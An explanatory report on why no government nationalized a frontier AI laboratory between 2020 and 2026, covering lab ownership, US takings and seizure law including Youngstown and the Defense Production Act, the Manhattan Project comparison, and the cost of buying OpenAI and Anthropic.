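# Why no government nationalized a frontier AI laboratory between 2020 and 2026

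## What would count as nationalizing an AI laboratory, and did any government do it?

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the most capable in the world. These models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, hold a conversation, look for security flaws in code and work for hours on a task. Making one takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, a small pool of skilled researchers and a great deal of money. Between 2020 and the end of 2026, private companies built the leading models. Governments bought access to the models, wrote rules about them and had disputes with the companies, but no government took over a laboratory.

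Governments have usually kept tighter control over technologies this important. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how the US government might run AGI development itself, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where the state was far more involved. Whether this contrast needs a special explanation depends on what nationalizing a laboratory would have meant, and writers on AI use "nationalization" for almost anything from a subsidy to a seizure.

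### The laboratories and their owners

"At or near the most capable" is a relative standard, so the laboratories that meet it change over time. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's yearly survey, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the front. The lead among them changes quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed a Google model at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The other American companies in the group are Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

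The other large group is Chinese. Arena, a website where people vote between answers from unnamed models, gives a rough idea of how far it trails the leader. In the mid-October ranking in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Google model led with 1525 points, and the best Chinese entry, from the startup Moonshot, was sixteenth with 1488. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai followed within ten points of Moonshot, while DeepSeek and Tencent placed on narrower boards for coding and web design. The votes record what users like, only a loose proxy for ability, but they are good enough to identify which companies belong on a list of frontier laboratories.

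| Laboratory | Country | Owner in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | A nonprofit foundation has control; Microsoft and other investors hold large shares |
| Anthropic | United States | Public shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of votes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (head office in London) | Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta's AI division | United States | Meta, a listed company |
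| xAI | United States | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi's AI divisions | China | Their listed parent companies |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai | China | Founders and outside investors |

At the two American startups, owning shares does not necessarily bring control. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation kept control when the commercial business was reorganized in October 2025, although Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. The filing before the sale gave Amazon 14.7 percent and Google 13.7 percent, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that a company belonging to the founders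 would have 50.1 percent of the votes. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) valued Amazon's and Google's holdings at more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. A government that bought in on the same terms could spend that much and still have no vote on what Anthropic trained, released or refused to do.

### From reporting rules to full operation

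Nationalization here means a government taking majority ownership, or full operating control, of an existing private company, with or without its consent. Governments can also take many lesser measures, and it helps to rank them by how far each one displaces the owners. The examples come from other industries.

| Measure, weakest first | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Information | American banks must tell the Treasury about cash transactions above $10,000 |
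| Contracts | Work on agreed terms | DuPont built and ran the US government's plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War |
| Compelled orders | Work that the company may not refuse | In 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first, to make General Motors build ventilators |
| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions, with little or no ownership | Washington obtained one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025 |
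| Minority stake | A part of any gains, often without votes | The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
| Majority ownership | The power to choose the board | The US Treasury took about 61 percent of General Motors during its 2009 bankruptcy |
| Full operation by the state | Day-to-day command | Washington ran the country's railroads from the end of 1917 to 1920 |

Only the last two rows count as nationalization. They are separate because either can happen without the other. In 2009 the Treasury owned most of General Motors but left executives to run it, while in 1917 the government took over running the railroads and shareholders kept their shares. A takeover counts as nationalization even if the company consents, as General Motors did when it accepted a rescue it wanted.

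The ranking is rough in the middle. A compelled order may constrain a company more in a week than a passive 10 percent holding does in ten years, and a golden share with a broad veto can be more useful to a government than a larger stake without votes. The ranking therefore shows how much of the owners' position the state has taken, but is a poor guide to how much influence the state has.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sets a much lower threshold. Kalash argues that nationalization usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and national-security vetoes, and rarely with a seizure. On that reading, the nationalization of AI has already begun. Governments did move in this direction, and a definition based only on ownership can miss a real change in who makes decisions. But Kalash's definition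 is too broad. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, had put a reported $4.5 billion into Anthropic by the time of the company's listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. If any public stake begins a nationalization, Singapore had begun to nationalize an American company, and nobody describes it that way. Under so broad a definition, there would also be no absence of nationalization for this report to explain.

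The narrow definition also seems to give a slightly perverse result in a case that Hastings-Woodhouse raises. A president might use the Defense Production Act to steer the country's supply of AI computing power into a government project. Private companies could then no longer train frontier models, even though their owners kept all their shares. Under the narrow definition, this would be a nationalization only if the state also ran the companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this, and no president has tried it, so how one classifies the case does not affect whether any government nationalized a laboratory between 2020 and 2026.

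### The record to December 2026

The laboratories did face the weaker measures at the top of the table. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results; President Trump's administration reversed it in January 2025. The government also used Anthropic's models in classified systems under contract. In mid-2026 it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it remained unclear afterwards who had the authority to make such a decision. Of the measures in the table, the restriction most resembles a compelled order, since it held back a product temporarily without changing the company's shareholding, board or staff.

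Discussions of government ownership did not go beyond a minority stake. According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan 2026), OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5 percent stake in July 2026, while Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. The article also reports that Trump told TIME he would not nationalize the laboratories, but said he "might" take shares in them.

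It is easy to establish that no government took over the American companies, because their ownership is documented. Anthropic's November filing left its founders with the majority of votes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), published on December 4, still describes the foundation as controlling OpenAI's commercial business. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are listed companies that would have to disclose a new majority owner.

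The Chinese evidence is a little weaker. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are also publicly listed, but DeepSeek and Moonshot publish far less about themselves, so outside observers have to rely on analysts. A mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review describes the Chinese developers as private and quasi-private firms. It calls Beijing's approach "state steering", in which the authorities can use model registration, data rules, procurement and control over computing resources, and so have less need to seize anything. "Quasi-private" indicates that company and state are less clearly separated in China than in California, but it does not mean that the state had taken over a developer, and no report of a takeover had surfaced by December 2026.

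A few developers did belong to governments, among them the Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government founded, and the AI arm of Russia's state-controlled Sberbank. These developers were not nationalized, because they never had a private owner for the state to displace. India's government was reported to be considering a small stake in the private developer Sarvam in return for public support. That would be a minority stake, like the US government's in Intel, and Sarvam was not at the frontier.

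### Why the Manhattan Project was not a nationalization

Proposals for the US government to take charge of AI often invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a similar program for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The Manhattan Project is not a precedent for taking over an industry, though, because there was no atomic bomb industry to take over in 1942.

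The federal government created the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt tentatively approved it in January 1942, and the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to manage it. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) explains that the physicists and engineers the project needed did not work for the federal government, so the Army managed the project and hired universities and companies to do the work. The University of California operated the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and DuPont, the chemical manufacturer, designed, built and operated the reactors at Hanford.

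DuPont's terms show that this was far from a takeover. The company hesitated to join because it had little experience with nuclear reactors, and the general in charge, Leslie Groves, had to persuade it. Once in, it insisted on complete control of its part of the work. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes a contract that covered the company's costs plus a fee of one dollar, because DuPont's leaders feared being accused of war profiteering again, as they had been after the First World War. The government received all patents and in return covered DuPont against losses. When the war ended, DuPont asked to be replaced, which a nationalized company could not have done. Groves regretted the decision and the secretary of war pleaded with the company to stay, but its president declined because DuPont had promised to stay only until October 31, 1946.

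The government did take private property, in the form of land. In early 1943 it told about 1,500 people in and around the Hanford site that it had acquired their land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. After the war Congress made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly and kept the plants in public ownership, while private firms and universities continued to run them under contract. That arrangement still exists at the Energy Department's laboratories.

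The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, against an early estimate of $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project took 1 percent of federal spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a lower figure, $1.89 billion, mainly because it stops at the end of 1945. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Contractors made far more hires than that, around 610,000 by the end of 1946, partly because 20 percent of construction workers at Hanford left each month.

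So a government could found an AI project on this model, owning the buildings and hiring existing companies to run it, without nationalizing any of them. But frontier AI companies already exist, whereas no company was building atomic bombs when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats a US national project as one of four possible futures and lists how it would bring in existing developers among the unsolved questions.

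### Explaining something that did not happen

A nationalization that never took place leaves historians no date, no decree and no minister's explanation of the decision. Three features of the record on the laboratories also make it hard to interpret.

Property law, the cost of buying such companies, the risk that researchers would quit, the lack of a war, belief in free markets, lobbying and the availability of other kinds of control could each have been enough to prevent nationalization, so the outcome does not show which of them mattered. No government took over a frontier laboratory, so we also cannot compare laboratories that were seized with those left alone. Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that governments may never have wanted to act, in which case the obstacles to nationalization tell us little about why it didn't happen. Officials' statements help, but some give no reason.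 Trump's answer to TIME, for example, was a plain no.

Government takeovers are rare in any industry, and their absence usually goes unexplained. It calls for an explanation in AI because by 2026 officials were treating the models as matters of national security. It is much less puzzling for 2020, when few politicians had heard of the laboratories.

Three tests can narrow the field of explanations, even if they cannot settle it.

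- **Timing:** was the factor present throughout the period? Something that appeared only in 2025 cannot explain why nothing happened in 2023.
- **Comparison:** does takeover occur where the factor is absent? If governments that lack a certain constraint also left their laboratories alone, the constraint was at least not necessary.
- **Mechanism:** could the factor have stopped a government that wanted to act? This is a question about a hypothetical, and the evidence for it has to come from cases where a government did try, usually in another industry.

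American energy policy in the 1970s is a useful practice case because it also involves something that did not happen. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the federal government reorganized its energy agencies, and President Carter called the effort the moral equivalent of war. But the effort did not produce a program like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings, and in 2009 the Congressional Research Service asked how it differed from them.

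Lack of federal money may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Between 1975 and 1980, federal spending on energy technology averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo and well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. It was smaller relative to the economy, at 0.1 percent of output in the peak year compared with 0.4 percent for each of the other two.

Who the customer was may be a better explanation. The government was the only buyer of atomic bombs and moon rockets, whereas new energy technology had to sell to households and businesses. That was true throughout the period, so the explanation is consistent with the timing. It also fits the comparison between programs, because a crash program followed in both cases where the state was the buyer. Synthetic fuel shows the mechanism. Washington could pay for plants to make the fuel, and set up a corporation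 to support them, but it could not make the fuel worth buying once oil became cheap. The corporation closed in 1986 because of falling prices, environmental problems, poor management and a lack of support from the Reagan administration, among other causes.

The bomb and the moon landing each had a single clear goal as well as a single customer, while energy policy pursued clean, cheap and secure supplies at once. These cases therefore cannot show whether the customer or the goal explains the different outcomes. Comparisons between countries over AI have the same problem, because the United States and China differ in property law, ideology and the state's everyday control over companies.

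## Did governments have the legal power to take over a laboratory?

The US Constitution permits nationalization if the government pays the owners and the order comes from someone with the authority to give it, which in practice means that Congress has to pass a law. These conditions applied throughout 2020 to 2026, so they could explain why no takeover happened in that period. Whether they do depends on who in Washington wanted one. The law would probably have stopped a president who acted alone, but Congress had the power throughout and never used it.

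### What the government would have had to pay for

The Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution's Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Courts normally measure this by fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, which makes a takeover expensive. The owner does not have to agree, and the government generally does not have to pay in advance if the owner has a reliable way to claim the money afterwards.

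Most of a laboratory's assets fall under the clause. Shares are the simplest case, because a majority of the votes gives control of the whole company, which keeps its contracts and debts. At Anthropic the government would have needed the founders' shares, since Amazon's and Google's carry no votes. Buildings and servers are ordinary property, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the government would also have needed an order against Microsoft, Amazon or Google to secure the machines the two companies train on.

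Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are less straightforward. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright does not cover them, because a mathematical process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Patents protect only specific inventions. Laboratories therefore rely on trade secrecy for their weights and for most of what they know about training. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had used one pesticide maker's data to approve competitors' products, without seizing anything physical, and the Court required compensation where the law had promised secrecy. On that reasoning, a government that copied a laboratory's weights and left the originals in place would probably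 still owe compensation.

It would be hard to say how much compensation a government would owe, because nobody sells the weights of a leading closed model on an open market. *Monsanto* does offer a procedure for setting the amount. The Court accepted a system in which an arbitrator valued the secrets first and the company could go to court only afterwards.

xAI invoked the Takings Clause over much less than a takeover. In December 2025 it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that such general summaries did not threaten any actual secret, and xAI appealed.

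An emergency exception sometimes lets the government take property without paying. The classic cases involve destruction, as when the US Army blew up oil depots in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese. The exception probably would not cover a business that the government means to keep running for years.

The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so the government could not take a laboratory's employees even if it paid compensation. Researchers could resign from a nationalized laboratory as they could from a private one. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at one of the laboratories, notes that researchers there already move between companies at will.

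### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on whether a president may seize companies without approval from Congress comes from the Korean War. In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract, and the union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that nearly every weapon needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger the troops.

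Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep collecting revenue and paying dividends. The seizure was still a nationalization in the sense used here, because the government had taken full operating control.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case. The justices ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

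Justice Hugo Black wrote in the Court's opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had voted down a proposal to let presidents seize property to deal with strikes. The government's lawyers relied instead on the president's general executive power and his role as commander in chief. Black answered that military command in a theater of war does not extend to taking over factories at home to prevent a strike, which was a matter for lawmakers.

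Truman had other options. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that a 1947 labor law would have let him order the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. The Defense Production Act, then two years old, also contained a seizure procedure, but the government's lawyers told the Court it was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

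The decision was therefore about who may order a seizure. Black wrote that Congress's power to authorize the taking of private property for public use was beyond question.

Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson argued that a president's power varies with the position of Congress, and he described three situations. The table applies them to a president who orders the seizure of a frontier laboratory.

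| Position of Congress | President's power | Application to a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorized the action | At its greatest; courts presume that the action is valid | Requires a new law, or an order that fits one of the narrow seizure statutes that remain |
| Congress has neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | The government's likely argument: no statute deals with who may own an AI laboratory |
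| Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed the action | At its lowest | The companies' likely argument: Congress has set conditions for seizing industry, and this order ignores them |

Jackson put the steel seizure in his last category, presidential acts that conflict with the will of Congress, because Congress had already provided three procedures and Truman had used none of them. A seizure of OpenAI or Anthropic by presidential order would probably have belonged there too, since Congress has written rules for seizing industrial plants and let a broader power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The government's best reply would have been that those rules concern factories and that Congress was not thinking about software in 1953. That argument would have aimed to move the case into Jackson's uncertain middle category, where he conceded that the outcome tends to depend more on the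 pressure of events than on legal theory. A president who could point to an imminent catastrophe would have had a better chance there.

*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited *Youngstown* in its complaint when it sued the government in March 2026 over a different measure.

In one respect, *Youngstown* offers a laboratory less protection than it gave the steel companies. Truman held the mills for nearly eight weeks before the Court ruled, and the owners then got them back in much the same condition. Model weights are computer files, which officials could copy during a seizure. A court could order them to delete their copies but would struggle to make sure that nobody had kept one, so a government could have kept the weights even after an unlawful seizure ended.

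### Seizure laws that are still in force

Two statutes allow the government to take over a plant, and a president who met their conditions would have Congress's approval.

The wider of the two dates from 1948 and appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Utilization of industry*. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized solely for the armed forces. If a company refuses the order, or fills it late or badly, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and run it to produce those goods. The government then pays a fair rental, and workplace laws continue to apply. Any order above $25 million must first go to the armed services committees of Congress for 60 days, during which either chamber can vote to reject it.

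The statute appears to come close to what a takeover would need, but it fits a laboratory badly. It covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services, whereas a laboratory usually sells access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. It also covers only the production of what the military ordered. An official who relied on it could perhaps have made a data center produce a military model, but would have had no authority over the company's research program or its civilian business.

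The other statute, *Industrial mobilization* in the U.S. Code, applies in time of war or when war is imminent. It lets the president seize a plant that can make arms or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces if the owner refuses an order, again for a fair rental. It does not define when war is imminent, so a determined administration might have interpreted the term broadly. Neither statute transfers ownership, and no president used either one against an AI company.

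### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The Defense Production Act (DPA) came up far more often in arguments about AI. It originally had seven parts, called titles, but Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

| Title | What it allows, or allowed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Putting government orders first; requiring companies to accept contracts; allocating materials, services and facilities | In force |
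| II | Requisitioning private property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force |
| IV | Ceilings on prices and wages | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settling labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and real-estate credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Gathering information; voluntary agreements among companies; definitions | In force |

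Title II of the Defense Production Act would have come closest to authorizing a takeover. It was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills, but his lawyers found its procedure too slow. After Title II lapsed in 1953, the president could still use the Act to influence what a company produced and for whom, but not to take its property.

Title I, the strongest remaining part of the Defense Production Act, gives the president two powers. A priority order moves the government to the front of the queue for something a company already sells. Defense agencies routinely use these orders, including for software. Allocation goes further by letting the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories,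 but has rarely used it since, so courts have had little occasion to define its limits.

Before using Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An AI model fits the scarcity requirement poorly because copying one costs almost nothing. The computing power needed to run it is scarce, so an order for computing time would have had a stronger legal basis than an order for the model itself.

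Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government offers companies money, which they can decline. In October 2026 the Trump administration used Title III to put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported.

President Biden's reporting order of October 2023 rested on Title VII. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and how they protected the models' weights, and companies had to report very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department began drafting rules to require regular reports, but the Trump administration withdrew the order before the rules took effect. The Cairo Review argues that the order, though not a seizure, made it normal for the state to supervise frontier models. That overstates its effect, since the requirement lasted about 15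 months and many Republicans condemned even that as overreach.

Most of the Act's powers are also temporary, and Congress has to renew them periodically. It missed the deadline in 2025, and the main powers lapsed from October to November. Agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress then extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense law extended it again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) lists a further extension to December 11, 2026. That extension was part of a stopgap budget law that President Trump signed on September 2. In early December the Act was therefore still in force but due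 to expire within days.

### An order for access and an order to retrain

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, whose contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether such an order would be legal depends on what it would require the company to do.

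One possible order would have required Anthropic to supply the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power explicitly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service it sells, so an unrestricted Claude is a product it does not offer. The Act's regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the dispute open but thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage.

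An order to retrain Claude to remove the limits built into the model itself would have been much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it has never made. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein draws on, argues that Congress would have to state such a power plainly. Courts have also grown suspicious of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague statutes, and the Supreme Court had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government does have an argument from the Act's text, which defines services to include developing critical technology.

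Rozenshtein compares an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) forcing a laboratory to retrain its model to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple's help, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on an old procedural law, while the DPA explicitly grants the power to compel companies. Forced retraining would also raise a question still unsettled in the courts, whether a company's choices about its model's behavior are speech protected by the First Amendment.

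Neither order would have made the government an owner, and Anthropic would have remained free to run the rest of its business. If the law is doubtful even for retraining one model, the DPA offers very little support for running the whole company. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memo by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that even a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models, a milder measure, would almost certainly need new legislation.

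### How much the law explains

The steel case is good evidence that the law can stop a president from taking over companies. Truman seized the mills during a war, hours before a strike, and the courts still made him return them. A president who tried to seize a laboratory between 2020 and 2026 would have faced the same precedent with a weaker claim of necessity, because the models remained on sale to the government throughout.

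But the obstacle applies only to a president acting alone. Congress had enabled both of Washington's earlier takeovers, of the railroads and of General Motors. A 1916 law authorized the president to take control of transport in wartime, and the Treasury rescued General Motors in 2009 with money that Congress had approved during the financial crisis.

General Motors also agreed to its rescue. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* draws the same contrast between Truman, who acted against the mill owners' wishes, and the Trump administration, which took shares in companies with their consent. *Youngstown* is much less of an obstacle when the owner is willing to sell. The government then mainly needs money, which Congress also controls.

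jhallard's essay assumes, without trying to prove it, that current law matters little because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite it. This is largely right about the powers of Congress, since the Constitution would have allowed a statute that nationalized OpenAI at a fair price. But it understates how hard such a statute would have been to pass, because a bill needs a majority in the House and usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate.

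Congress did not come close to passing a law that authorized a takeover. It extended the DPA three times between November 2025 and September 2026 and never restored the requisition power. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would have allowed Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The limit would have been modest, because presidents declare emergencies easily, and the members were considering industrial policy in general rather than AI. Still, the bill would have narrowed the president's power to issue such orders and offered no new power to take over companies. The law therefore explains well why no president seized a laboratory by decree, but it cannot explain why Congress did not authorize a takeover.

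Some legislatures can nationalize a company much more easily. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and Jackson noted in 1952 that Parliament faces no written constitutional limits when it gives powers to ministers. Parliament passed the law for nationalizing the bank Northern Rock in three days in February 2008, and in April 2025 it gave ministers control over steelmaking at British Steel's Scunthorpe plant in a single Saturday. The European Convention on Human Rights gives owners some protection, but in 1986 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's nationalization of its aircraft and shipbuilding companies, despite former owners' complaints that they were paid far below market value. Britain left Google DeepMind alone even though its head office is in London, but DeepMind belongs to an American company, and seizing it would have meant a confrontation with Washington.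 France is a better comparison because its leading AI developer, Mistral, is a French company. The French parliament nationalized several industrial groups and most of the large banks by statute in 1982, and it could have done the same to Mistral, which also stayed private.

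## Did private money and revenue make a takeover too costly or unnecessary?

A law to nationalize OpenAI or Anthropic would have required public money, because the owners had a right to compensation. People who cite money as the reason no takeover happened usually argue either that private investors were already paying for everything a government AI project would have paid for, so the state had no reason to step in, or that the companies had become too expensive to buy.

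If price was the obstacle, governments should have shown more interest in the early 2020s, when the laboratories were cheap, whereas price would hardly have mattered if private funding had made a takeover unnecessary.

### What private companies spent

Frontier models need computing centers, and most of these belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run them on the largest scale. The table shows the hyperscalers' capital spending as given in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and compares it with two famous government programs. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $36 billion in today's money, according to TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo*. The Apollo program cost $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

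| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Multiple of the whole Manhattan Project | Multiple of the whole Apollo program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 12 | 1.3 |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | 22 | 2.5 |

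The 2026 figure looks about right. Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $515 billion of spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the first nine months of the year in *Follow the CAPEX*, and the four companies expected to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year.

Federal spending on AI research was tiny by comparison. The White House asked Congress for $3.1 billion for fiscal 2024, according to *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2024), and $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026, according to NITRD (2026), the federal program that coordinates computing research. The four companies' spending in 2026 was more than 250 times the fiscal 2026 request. The federal figure covers research while the corporate one covers buildings and chips, but no choice of definitions would close a gap that large.

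The early rows of the table are a weaker guide to spending on frontier AI, because most capital spending in 2020 went to ordinary cloud services, search engines and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Even in 2025, nearly $40 billion of Amazon's total went to its retail business, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

Investment in the laboratories themselves is a better measure for the early years, and it was modest. By October 2025 Microsoft had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Together these investments, spread over six years, came to less than the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Washington could easily have matched them, so private money did not shut the government out of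 AI in those years, though it meant the laboratories did not have to ask for public funding.

By 2026 the government would have found it much harder to match private spending. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a national AI project that the government starts, that pools private computing power, and that spends a similar share of the economy to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Both peaked at about 0.4 percent of output. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, that is about $125 billion a year, around a sixth of what the four companies expected to spend in 2026.

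Officials seem to have counted on private money. The budget document for fiscal 2026 describes federal AI work as research that "intentionally complements industry investments". In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, but Congress appropriated far less. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, at the White House, but OpenAI, SoftBank and their partners were to raise the money.

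This is good evidence about why the United States had no government AI project, but weaker evidence about takeovers, because a state may want to take over a company for reasons other than funding it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 concerned a model that Anthropic had already paid to build. The military could afford to use Claude but wanted a say over the conditions, an issue that private investment had done nothing to settle.

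### The cost of buying OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed at $126 on December 4, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German stock-market report. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year in total.

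| Item | Amount | Share of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its November 2026 valuation | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
| Anthropic, at its closing price on December 4, 2026 | $1.66 trillion | 24% |
| Both companies | $2.91 trillion | 42% |
| Anthropic's commitments to future spending | $0.90 trillion | 13% |
| Total | $3.81 trillion | 54% |

The purchase price in the table is probably too low because Anthropic's market value counts only shares already issued. Holders of options and similar rights would want payment too. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that at the offering price of $83, the company was worth $1.1 trillion without those rights and $1.5 trillion with them. At $126 a share, including them raises Anthropic's value to roughly $2.3 trillion and the price of both companies to about $3.5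 trillion, or half a year's federal spending.

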